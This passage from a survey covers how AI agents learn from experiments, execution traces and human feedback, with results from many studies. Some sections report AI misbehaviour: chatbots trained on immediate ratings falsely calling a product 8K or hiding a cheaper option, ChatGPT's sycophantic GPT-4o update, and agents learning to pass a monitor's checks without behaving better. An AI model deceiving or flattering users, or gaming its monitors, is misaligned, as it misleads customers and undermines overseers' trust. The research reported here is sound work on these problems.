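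Executions cost time, so Su and colleagues also studied which changes to run. Their targeted method starts with 60 random changes, one in each training system. In each of three further rounds it scores 960 candidates and runs the best 100. The score multiplies three numbers:

- how much separately trained copies of the model disagree about what the change will break
- how far their predictions depart from the dependency graph, a map of which components use which
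- how rarely the explorer has tried that type of change.

They measured predictions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the predicted set misses broken components or includes intact ones. With 100 records, the targeted method scored 0.529 and random choice scored 0.399. Assuming that a change breaks everything connected to it in the dependency graph scored 0.431, so 100 random records gave worse predictions than the graph alone. The first 60 of the targeted method's records were also random, so its advantage came from the 40 executions it chose, or partly from luck in the random draw.

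Better predictions are useful only if they improve decisions, so the main test measured decisions. A 3-billion-parameter agent saw a planned change, listed the components it might affect and chose which of them to update in advance. Each task started with a return of 1. The agent lost 0.25 for every service left broken, 0.05 for every advance update and 0.05 for releasing the change. On 40 tasks in unseen synthetic systems, training on executed consequences raised the average return from 0.721 to 0.773. The average number of broken services per task fell from 0.60 to 0.36, which added 0.059 to the return, but the agent also made slightly more advance updates, which reduced the net gain to 0.052.

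On real software libraries, the return rose from 0.453 to 0.613, while the number of broken components per task fell only from 0.387 to 0.309. By the same formula, the drop in broken components accounts for about 0.02 of the gain, so most of the gain would have to come from making fewer unnecessary updates.

Choosing carefully what to execute mattered less as the data grew. With 360 records, agents trained on random changes had a return of 0.772, against 0.765 for the targeted method. On real libraries, targeting found more failures that the dependency graph had missed (24.4% of changes, against 15.7% for random choice). However, the model's probabilities were more accurate after the random round, with a Brier score of 0.143 against 0.164. One possible reason is that a sample picked for its failures misrepresents how common failures are.

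Su and colleagues did not include an ordinary fine-tuning control, so it is also unclear how much of the agent's improvement comes from learning consequences in particular. However, they adapted two existing methods that train a model to predict what the agent itself will observe. These reached 0.740 and 0.754 on the synthetic tasks, so predicting effects elsewhere in the system seems to provide some further benefit.

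Checking every component sometimes works better than relying on predictions. In a companion test, a plan based on the model's predictions scored 0.757. Checking every component scored 0.826 when the penalty per check was 0.01, and 0.780 when it was 0.02. If that trend continued, the two approaches would score the same at a penalty of about 0.025 per check, a tenth of the penalty for a broken service.

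### Recovering from mistakes in household tasks

*EgoVine* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses saved states to train agents on household tasks. It starts from annotated first-person cooking videos, which an earlier project had turned into rule-based worlds. In these worlds, an action such as opening a cabinet has fixed preconditions and effects. A video shows one successful way to do a task, but not what happens after a wrong move.

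Restoring states also helps assign credit to individual actions. Suppose the agent tries two actions from the same state and continues three times from each. If the first action leads to success in two of its three continuations and the second in one, their averages are 2/3 and 1/3. Compared with the overall average of 1/2, the first action gets +1/6 and the second −1/6. Both actions start from the same state, so earlier steps can't explain the difference. The actual score also counts partial progress and wasted steps.

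Comparing branches added little. A model with half a billion parameters succeeded in 215 of 338 attempts after its initial training and in 269 after further training that included many examples of recovering from mistakes. An update that compared branches then raised this to 274, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. The comparison update took a larger model from 261 to 263, and 51 of that model's 89 groups of branches gave no training signal because all the branches in the group scored the same.

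Saved states were more valuable as places to search for repairs. A search from 487 states that an agent had reached in training found a way to finish the task from 401 of them, including 200 from failed runs that a developer who kept only successful runs would have discarded. Restoring a state instead of replaying the steps that led to it, and reusing steps already computed, together made execution 3.5 times faster on a fixed set of candidates. Cheng and colleagues have not measured whether the training transfers to new video sources.

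Branching, which means trying different actions from the same starting state, requires a copy of the environment because a real customer can't be returned to the moment before a refund. The results apply to the real environment only to the extent that the copy behaves the same way.

### Does causal structure help a model predict?

Instead of changing the data through experiments, developers can build into the model the assumption that an action directly sets some variables and affects others only through them. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested when this helps. An ordinary model can learn the effects of actions without this assumption if the log covers the relevant actions and includes everything that influenced both action and outcome. In the refund table, for example, a model with access to mood can do so. Madapathi expected the assumption to help mainly with large systems,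 scarce data and combinations of actions absent from training.

The tests used seven synthetic systems with 10 or 20 variables each. At about half of the steps in the training data, the program set one randomly chosen variable to a random value, so the data already came from a randomised experiment. The structured model has a small separate network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into each one. A planner used each model to simulate six possible actions three steps ahead and rejected any whose predicted result was unsafe. The table scales the rate of safety violations so that 0 is the rate for a planner that has the system's true equations and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

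| Model used by the planner | 10 variables, action sets one | 10 variables, action sets two | 20 variables, action sets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best unstructured model | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Structured, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. The advantage of structure is clearer for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. When the model had to learn its own internal variables, structure made it perform worse than every unstructured model. An action on the third observed variable was applied to the model's third internal variable, but nothing in training made the two correspond.

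These results replace an earlier version of the paper, which reported that the structured model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, a common type of neural network. Madapathi re-ran the original code and withdrew the claim. In every run, the structured model had learned an empty graph, with no links between variables, so it predicted each variable from the action alone. The earlier version presented the error count of 8 as evidence of precise learning, but the errors were the 8 links in the true graph, all of which the model had missed.

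The original test was also flawed. Every action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model didn't need to predict any indirect effects. The unsafe values were also outside the range used in training. When Madapathi moved them into that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

The corrected study is more careful, but it includes no language-model agents, and its systems have the same form as the structured model, which favours that model. It is not known whether the advantage would hold in a shop's order system.

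### Cost, ethics and time

An experiment can worsen outcomes while it runs. In the refund example, the old agent keeps 640 of 1,000 customers. Random assignment keeps about 625, because it gives fewer refunds to the angry customers, who benefit most from them. Leaving aside the cost of the refunds, the shop loses about 15 customers to learn that refunding everyone would keep 700. That loss is worth accepting to measure an effect of 15 points, but measuring an effect of 1.5 points equally well would require about a hundred times as many customers.

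Some experiments are unacceptable however useful their data would be. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care to get better training data, so medical models have to learn from the data that exist. The shop has more freedom, but it shouldn't randomise whether a customer gets a refund that the law requires. It can randomise between acceptable options, such as an immediate refund and a request for a photograph, but it will then learn nothing about the options it ruled out.

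Most experiments are also short. LinkedIn's lasted eight weeks, Madapathi's planner looked three steps ahead, and Su and colleagues' model predicts only the immediate effect of a change. A 30-day refund experiment would miss delayed outcomes, such as whether customers learn over a year that complaining gets them refunds.

Even a well-run experiment measures an effect only for the people and conditions in it. The 15-point rise in retention in the example is an average over equal numbers of angry and calm customers. If four fifths of next year's complaints come from calm customers, the same refunds will raise retention by only 12 points.

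## Execution traces

An agent produces an execution trace every time it works, so collecting traces takes almost no extra work. Controlled experiments take planning, and some customers get worse treatment during them. After a month the shop might have thousands of logged refund conversations, though the logs alone do not show which refunds were right.

### What a trace leaves out

An agent's trace often includes checks of its own work, but these can all pass even when the job is incomplete. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 realistic work tasks to compare the software that connects models to their tools. In one task, an agent had to collect documents from participants. It received a list showing that one person had sent a revised résumé and a declaration that was still valid. The agent downloaded only the résumé, marked the declaration as missing in its register and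 sent the person an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had selected and found no errors, and the register and reminder were consistent with each other, although both were wrong. The benchmark therefore scores only the final files and application data, and Yao and colleagues use traces to explain the failures.

A trace also contains only what the logging program captures. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a language model trained partly on traces of Python programs. The tracer recorded a function's local variables after each line, but not global variables or effects outside the program, so a line that only sends an email appears to change nothing.

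### Imitating successful runs

The simplest way to train on traces is to keep the runs that succeeded and fine-tune a model to reproduce the agent's steps. The tool outputs usually stay in as context, but the model is not trained to reproduce them. The runs may come from the model being trained or from a stronger one.

In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this on a long and difficult job in which an agent trains another model. They collected 350 runs on 350 benchmarks. Each run had to follow the rules and close more than half of the gap between an untuned base model and a reference version tuned to follow instructions. For example, if the base model scored 20 and the reference scored 60, the agent's model had to score above 40. They fine-tuned the open model GLM-5.3 on these runs, then gave it ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small model at each of six tasks.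 Imitating whole runs raised GLM-5.3's overall score from 36.56 to 45.61.

The successful runs still contained steps that a model should not imitate. GLM-5.3 itself judged the analysis, choice and execution in 90,738 decision records, and 6,882 of them (7.58%) were labelled problematic. In one run, the agent chose to mix two kinds of data in a ratio of 55 to 45 and then built a different mixture. In two others, it waited for an evaluation without confirming that it had started. The share was higher for decisions about choosing data sources (12.80%) and optimising an implementation (16.89%).

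Zheng and colleagues then trained a second version that could read the problematic steps as context but did not learn to reproduce them. It scored 48.24 and beat the first version on all six tasks. Two cruder filters did slightly worse than no filter. One excluded messages with failed tool calls, even though such calls can be part of a sensible attempt, and gave 45.12. The other kept only the steps most important to finishing the task, including any that were done badly, and gave 43.21.

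The benefit of imitation is clearer than the benefit of filtering. The original agent's score on the writing task alone ranged from 25.79 to 52.57 across three runs, so chance could account for part of the 2.63-point gain from filtering. The labels are also hard to assess. Although human reviewers accepted 97.5% of a sample of 400 quality judgements, a judge that approved every decision would have been right more than 90% of the time. The filter was coarse, because one message often involves several decisions and Zheng and colleagues excluded the whole message if any of them failed. They also excluded messages linked to no decision. Together, these exclusions removed about a quarter of the training text.

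In other cases, a model learns almost nothing by imitating execution traces. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt the same task several times with its earlier attempts in view. On 749 software tasks, the model solved 76.4% with the earlier attempts in view and 5.3% without them. Fine-tuning on the raw records of those attempts raised the success rate without them in view to only 8.0%. On six text-adventure games, the same fine-tuning lowered the average score from 18.5 to 17.8.

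The records did contain useful information. In a second method, the model read a condensed version of the record, went back to each recorded step and wrote the action it would now take. A copy without access to the record then learned to produce those actions. This raised success on the software tasks to 51.4% and the average game score to 43.8, with no further runs in the environment. The raw records were full of repeated exploration, and direct imitation probably taught the model to repeat the exploration rather than use what it had found. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, had removed the runs that failed. Gou and colleagues' main test used the tasks the records came from, so it measures how well a model retains lessons about known tasks more than how well it handles new ones.

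### Predicting the next state

A trace also records how an environment behaves. Each step contains a state, an action and the next state, so a model can learn to predict the next state from the first two. This training doesn't require knowing whether an attempt succeeded, so failed attempts are useful too, as they were for the robot hands. The Code World Model's training data includes three million runs by coding agents, whether or not the agent fixed the bug.

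Consider a function that sets y to 1 and then, for i = 0, 1 and 2 in turn, adds y × i to y. A model that answers immediately has to guess the result. A model trained on traces can write down the value of y after each pass through the loop (1, 2 and 6) and read off the answer. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, call this training Execution Tuning. They generated inputs for about 300,000 Python functions and traced more than 1.5 million executions. They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters and tested it on CruxEval, which asks for the output of short programs:

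| Training | Correct outputs on CruxEval |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.8% |
| Inputs and final outputs only | 49.3% |
| Traces (best version) | 79.7% |

Small errors add up over a program. One version predicted the full effect of a line correctly 96.3% of the time and needed 8.3 lines per program on average. If its errors were independent, it would get about 0.963^8.3 = 73% of programs right, and it got 73.3%. This version saw only the current state at each step, not the earlier ones, which hurt slightly on short programs but helped a lot on long ones. On a program that counts in binary, it once made 14,055 correct predictions in a row.

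Training on execution traces has so far done little to improve how well models write code. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added traces to ordinary coding examples in four ways. The best mixture raised first-attempt success on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, from 56.7% to 58.5%, while two of the other three lowered it. Meta's team found the same pattern when it trained small versions of its model on different mixtures of data. Adding Python traces raised the model's accuracy at predicting a program's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software bugs it fixed barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the coding agents' runs as well raised that share to 22.1%. Traces seem to help mainly with tasks that resemble the activity they record.

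Reasoning in ordinary language can work better than writing a trace, even for predicting outputs. The finished Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, was right 87.7% of the time when it wrote out a trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, though the reasoning took more than twice as much text.

In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) examined where this model fails. Text values made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the wrong answers. A language model reads text in tokens, and the same characters can fall into different tokens depending on their neighbours, so the model may miss a separator. The model made no errors in 70 tests on chains of five operations with numbers, lists and other kinds of data, but it was right only 25% of the time on chains of five text operations. It got single text operations right 95.3% of the time, which would give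 79% for five in a row if the errors were independent, so chaining itself makes text operations harder for the model.

Long programs caused two other problems. Writing out the state after every line can reach the model's token limit, which happened in 4.1% of HumanEval programs. The model also has to predict which command comes next, and one wrong command makes the later states wrong. In a test with long sequences of variable swaps, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. But when Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. This is encouraging for planning, where the agent proposes the actions and the model only has to predict their effects.

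### Scoring the result or each step

When a refund conversation of a dozen steps ends badly, the shop wants to know which step went wrong. Developers can score the final result alone (outcome supervision) or score each step (process supervision). Two early studies compared these approaches in mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer but not the reasoning behind it.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on primary-school problems. A model trained on final answers was wrong 23.5% of the time, and one trained to imitate human solutions step by step was wrong 22.3% of the time. The models differed more in their reasoning. For the best model trained directly on final answers, starting from a handful of worked examples, 12.4% of correct answers contained at least one wrong step,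 compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step scores. These rates are noisy because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error and 22.8% if one were enough.

To produce the step scores, annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was false or had to be undone before the solution could succeed. Every earlier step counted as correct, and everything from the mistake onwards counted as incorrect. This label shows where the mistake is, while a wrong final answer shows only that there is one.

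Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 99% give a score of 90%, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 18%. Out of many attempted solutions to each test problem, the solution it scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time. On questions from newly released exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

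The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the main comparison is imperfect. Step scores also worked better in a smaller test where the reward models were trained on the same solutions and a large reward model replaced the human labellers. Lightman and colleagues tested only how well reward models pick solutions and did not use them to train the model that writes the solutions. Their result therefore supports using step scores to find errors, but it is weaker evidence that an agent trained on them would perform better.

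Labelling individual steps takes a lot of work, even if experts review only the most informative ones. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) estimates step scores from labels that only accept or reject a run or its opening part. Its model predicts, after every step, the probability that the run is still acceptable. A step's score is the factor by which it changes this probability, so multiplying all the scores gives the final probability. Training adjusts the scores until their products match the labels.

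Suppose the predicted probabilities of an acceptable run over four steps are 0.98, 0.96, 0.24 and 0.24. The method assigns nearly all the blame to the third step, whose credit is 0.24 ÷ 0.96 = 0.25, and none to the fourth, whose credit is 1. It turns each credit into a penalty by taking the negative natural logarithm, so the third step's penalty is about 1.39. Reinforcement learning then raises the agent's ordinary reward while keeping the average total penalty per run below a limit. For a target of 90% acceptable runs, the limit is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, meeting this limit is enough to reach the target, because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms.

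Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without breaking a hidden safety limit. It kept the average safety cost under the limit on all eight tasks in the main comparison, using between 2,749 and 5,830 labelled runs per task. A simpler method with the same kind of information used at least 6,000 runs per task and exceeded the limit on five tasks. Staying safe reduced performance. On one running task, TraCeS earned a reward of 2,373, compared with 3,008 for a standard method that knew the true safety costs.

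The estimated costs tended to peak near the moment when a run broke the limit, but Low and colleagues treat them as proxies useful for control, not as the true cost of each step. The method assigns a higher cost to steps that are more common in rejected runs, so confounding is again a problem. If the refund agent apologises mostly in conversations that are already going badly, the apology may look harmful. Running the same conversation from a saved state with and without the apology would show whether it is, at least in a simulator. The method also assumes that a run cannot become acceptable again after a violation. This assumption fits a robot that has hit a wall better than a support agent that can still correct a $20 refund to $60.

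Step scores can also come from a monitor, which is a program or model that looks for misbehaviour in traces. But training an agent directly on the monitor's scores can make later traces less informative, because the agent may learn to produce traces that pass the monitor instead of behaving better.

### Learning what a tool needs and does

Traces can also teach a system about the agent's tools. Documentation usually explains how to call a tool, but an agent also needs to know its preconditions (what must be in place before the call) and its effects (what the call makes available). In *Contract2Tool*, Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer both from different kinds of evidence. A filter then used the results to select the tools shown to the agent at each step.

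A calendar search shows how documentation and traces differ. The documentation describes the search as returning a list of events, but the tool that changes an event needs an event identifier. Some models inferred from the documentation that the search produces only a list, which gave the filter no basis for offering the editing tool next. A trace records the state before and after the call, and comparing the two shows that the call added an identifier.

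Suresh Babu and Iyer checked the filter at 283 steps where they knew the right next tool. The filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps with what Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation, and in all of them with traces. In 102 complete tasks, agents that could see all 100 tools succeeded 77.5% of the time. Agents using the filter based on both documentation and traces succeeded 98.0% of the time and used about a tenth as many tokens. The success rate with handwritten descriptions of preconditions and effects was 99.0%.

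The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The 100 tools were synthetic and their outputs were imitations. The test's steps and most of the traces came from the benchmark's correct solutions, so the traces may have contained the changes that the test checked.

Successful traces are also better evidence of effects than of preconditions. If the refund agent always checks the delivery date before it issues a refund, its successful traces can't show whether the refund tool requires that check. A refund call that failed without the check would be better evidence, but the experiments included few failures. Documentation provides some of this missing information. With documentation, the models tested averaged a perfect F1 score for preconditions but only 0.77 for effects, lower than the 0.86 they achieved from the tools' names alone.

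### Privacy of logged data

Traces from real use contain personal data. The lamp trace holds the customer's name, address, order history and messages, and perhaps a photograph of their living room. It also includes every database row the agent looked up, even those it didn't use, so it can reveal much more than the final reply. A coding agent's trace may contain passwords or a company's private code. A model trained on such traces may repeat parts of them to someone else, and deleting the traces after training doesn't remove what the model has learned.

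The shop can log fewer fields, delete old traces and replace names and addresses with placeholders before training. Placeholders work better for database fields than for free text, where an account of an illness or accident may identify the customer. Removing details can also make a trace less useful. If the agent gave a larger refund because the customer lives on an island with no return service, the decision looks arbitrary without the address.

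Another option is to keep the task and replace the data. For *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues took goals and context partly from user logs and rebuilt the tasks with public materials and synthetic records. The shop could do the same with its refund conversations, but the result would be simulated data, with only the complications that someone thought to put in. Agents also need to protect the data they handle, and the benchmark gives a score of zero to any run that discloses sensitive data.

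## Human reviews and annotations

Suppose the shop has the whole trace of the lamp conversation and knows that the customer never disputed the $20 refund. It still doesn't know whether $20 was fair for a cracked shade, or whether a slow, careful reply is better than a quick one. These are questions about what matters, and the shop needs a reviewer to answer them because it can't get the answers from a log or a later event. That is the main reason to pay for human reviews when other kinds of data are cheaper.

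Reviewers can also set priorities in advance with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. It makes naming exactly five a hard rule and leaving out irrelevant detail only a principle. Language models now write many such rubrics, but somebody still has to decide whether the rubrics set the right priorities.

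### From comparisons to a reward model

Reviewers often compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. The supervisor might see two replies to the owner of the lamp, one that refunds $20 at once (A) and one that first asks for a photograph (B), and pick B. People can't read every reply an agent produces during reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model gives any output a score, r, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict the reviewers' choices.

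The usual formula for this prediction, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use in *RLHS*, is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_A)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. For each comparison, training lowers the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reviewer's choice. If B scores 1 point more than A and the reviewer picks B, the loss is 0.31. If the reviewer picks A, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is 2.7 times as large. If reviewers prefer B to A in 90% of comparisons, training moves the scores to about 2.2 points apart.

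Reinforcement learning then uses the score as the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's current probability to its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as probable has 0.23 subtracted from its reward. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the agent directly on the pairs of outputs.

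A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to the ones it learned from, and training moves the agent away from those. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, using the same model as the grader. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, periodically scored the stories in place of a human expert. Opus's scores rose, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. This is over-optimization, in which a higher score from the reward model stops meaning a better output beyond some point. Training that stopped before the fall achieved only 8% of the improvement from training on Opus's own scores.

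### Rating an outcome that has not happened yet

A reviewer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess at its consequences. A customer, for example, doesn't yet know whether the refund will arrive or whether the advice was sound. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that ratings collected immediately can mislead when the consequences come later.

Liang and colleagues describe a further problem, which is that the rating depends on the outcome the reviewer expects, and the system can influence that expectation. It can earn a higher rating by helping the customer more or by raising the customer's hopes. If the refund agent promises that the other $40 will follow within a week, the customer may give the agent 5 out of 5 before anyone finds out that the money isn't coming.

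To test this, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten product categories. In each conversation a customer chooses among three products. The chatbot sees a table with each product's price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them. The customer has an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. The study measures the customer's true utility as follows:

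- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In one conversation, a table listed televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) with 8K resolution but did not specify the resolution of B ($1,010). Buying C would give a utility of 1, and buying A would give 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K option, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C.

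The training used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. It played the customer, made the purchases and chose which of two chatbots had given the better service, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate feedback, it chose based on the conversations, while hindsight simulation first gave it a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

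Reinforcement learning on immediate feedback raised satisfaction with a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B to 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered utility to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have made one. With hindsight simulation, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was 0.18. This is a large improvement in utility, but the result is still modest, because a customer who ignored the chatbot and bought nothing would have scored 0. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

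The effects extended beyond shopping for a Llama-3-8B chatbot whose only training data in the study came from the shop. Its average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each completed one of ten shopping scenarios. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

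| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before participants learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost the same. A company that collected only this first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The differences in the other three rows are too large to be explained by chance variation among participants, but the study used only ten scenarios, imaginary purchases and chatbot answers written in advance.

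A separate check compared the simulated customer's preferences with those of people in ten training scenarios, each with 30 participants. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten. This supports using the model in place of people here, but a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed, and the scenarios had a clear right answer. In less clear-cut tasks, simulated users often give inflated ratings.

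### Do the simulated outcomes have to be accurate?

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator isn't given the conversation when it determines what the product is like. The chatbot can tell the customer that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing from raising false hopes.

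This is a good argument about the incentive to deceive, but the simulator's mistakes can still do harm. Suppose 30% of customers leave after a partial refund and 10% leave after a full one, but the shop's simulator has 10% leaving in both cases. A reviewer who sees the simulated outcomes will find no advantage in full refunds and may prefer the cheaper option. Training then teaches the agent to give partial refunds, even though it has made no false promises.

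There is little experimental evidence on how much the simulator's accuracy matters. In one test, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicts outcomes less accurately. Utility after reinforcement learning fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 under immediate feedback. But whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to simulate, since it depends on one entry in a table. The study did not include the harder test of deliberately biasing the simulator in a consistent direction.

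The paper's theorem limits the error from looking only N steps ahead, but not the error from a bad simulator, because it assumes that the outcomes shown are the real ones. The first error is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before and R is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 1.09 for 20 steps and 0.05 for 50, so a longer view brings the reviewer's choices closer to those of someone who sees everything that follows.

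Even an accurate outcome can mislead if it is incomplete. In one failure from the study, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only A did, and the customer bought A. The simulated outcome correctly showed that the racks were adjustable, but it didn't show that the customer could have saved $180. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback may still reward a chatbot for hiding information about the other products.

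### The flattering update to ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, had a similar problem in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

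OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later wrote that the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's automated tests looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted the users over the experts and later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of immediate reaction that the new reward had encouraged. None of the tests required before a release measured flattery. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems of this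 kind, even when A/B tests look good.

The incident fits the foresight problem, but the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes. People may also enjoy flattery for its own sake. In that case, showing them a simulated outcome before they rate the reply might help less than it did in the shop.

### Choosing what experts correct

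Expert reviewers are better placed to notice such problems, but their time is limited. In a support conversation with 17 steps, perhaps only one or two determined the outcome, and a supervisor who reads the whole conversation spends most of the time on the others. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) describes a method from Amazon for finding the decisions that determine the outcome.

The method runs the agent eight times on the same task and looks for points where several runs reached the same state but then acted differently. It scores each such decision by the mutual information between the action A and the final outcome O:

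I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photograph in four of eight runs and refunds at once in the other four. If every photograph leads to a $60 refund and every immediate refund is $20, the action determines the outcome and the score is 1 bit. If all eight runs end in a $20 refund, the score is 0 bits. If three of the four photograph runs and one of the other four runs end in a $60 refund, the score is 0.19 bits.

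The score depends on whether the outcomes differ, not on which one is right, so nobody has to grade the runs first. It can be used to find important decisions even in tasks where every run fails, as long as the runs fail in different ways. A score based only on success or failure would be zero for those tasks.

The expert then reads all the selected decisions together and writes one rule of two to four lines and a description of the mistake it prevents. The agent's parameters don't change. When the agent fails a task, its own model checks the attempt for that mistake. If the model finds the mistake, the agent tries again with the rule in its instructions. The whole process can be repeated on the remaining failures.

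Liu and colleagues tested the method with four small and medium-sized models on four benchmarks, including the retail test with simulated customers that Meituan took its training tasks from. Accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round and 11.7 points in the best of ten rounds. Four other ways of learning from the agent's experience used the same expert, but none raised accuracy by more than 1 point on average.

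A plain retry might have produced some of these gains. The second attempt happens only after a failure, so accuracy cannot fall below that of the first attempts. The system also relied on test programs to detect failed first attempts, and a shop often wouldn't know that an attempt had failed. The 11.7-point figure comes from the best of ten rounds, chosen afterwards, so it is higher than a user could expect. The expert was Claude Opus, a language model. A person could do the same job, but Liu and colleagues have not tested whether people would write equally useful rules or how long it would take them.

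It is also unclear how much the choice of decisions contributed. In one comparison across eight settings, selecting them by mutual information produced a gain of 12.5 points, and selecting them at random produced a gain of 8.2. But under the final test procedure, all the selection rules produced about the same gain after one round.

Ye and Benton had a similar result with reward models. They tried giving the expert the outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which the grader and expert disagreed most, but neither method produced a better grader than random selection. In both studies, getting an expert's explanation seems to have helped more than choosing what the expert should explain.

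Ye and Benton found more direct evidence for the value of explanations. In their most effective method, the expert assessed new outputs in writing every few hundred training steps, and the grader learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the score. The story-writing model reached the full improvement with a third as many expert assessments as direct training on the expert's scores needed, and about 80% of it with a twentieth as many. A second model, which wrote plans for research experiments, reached the full improvement with a tenth as many. Graders that learned only the expert's numerical scores were much easier to over-optimize against. The expert in these tests was again a language model, so the savings in human time are projected.

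### Language models as judges

The other way to save reviewers' time is to replace most reviewers with a language model. According to Lambert, one human comparison cost about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes more than $10, while a judgement from a leading model cost less than a cent. Developers use these judgements to compare models, train reward models and filter simulated data, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes.

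A model can judge answers using the same methods as a person. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) distinguishes between choosing the better of two answers and scoring one answer alone. The number of pairs to compare rises from 45 with 10 systems to 4,950 with 100. Scoring each answer alone avoids these comparisons, but the scores can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge.

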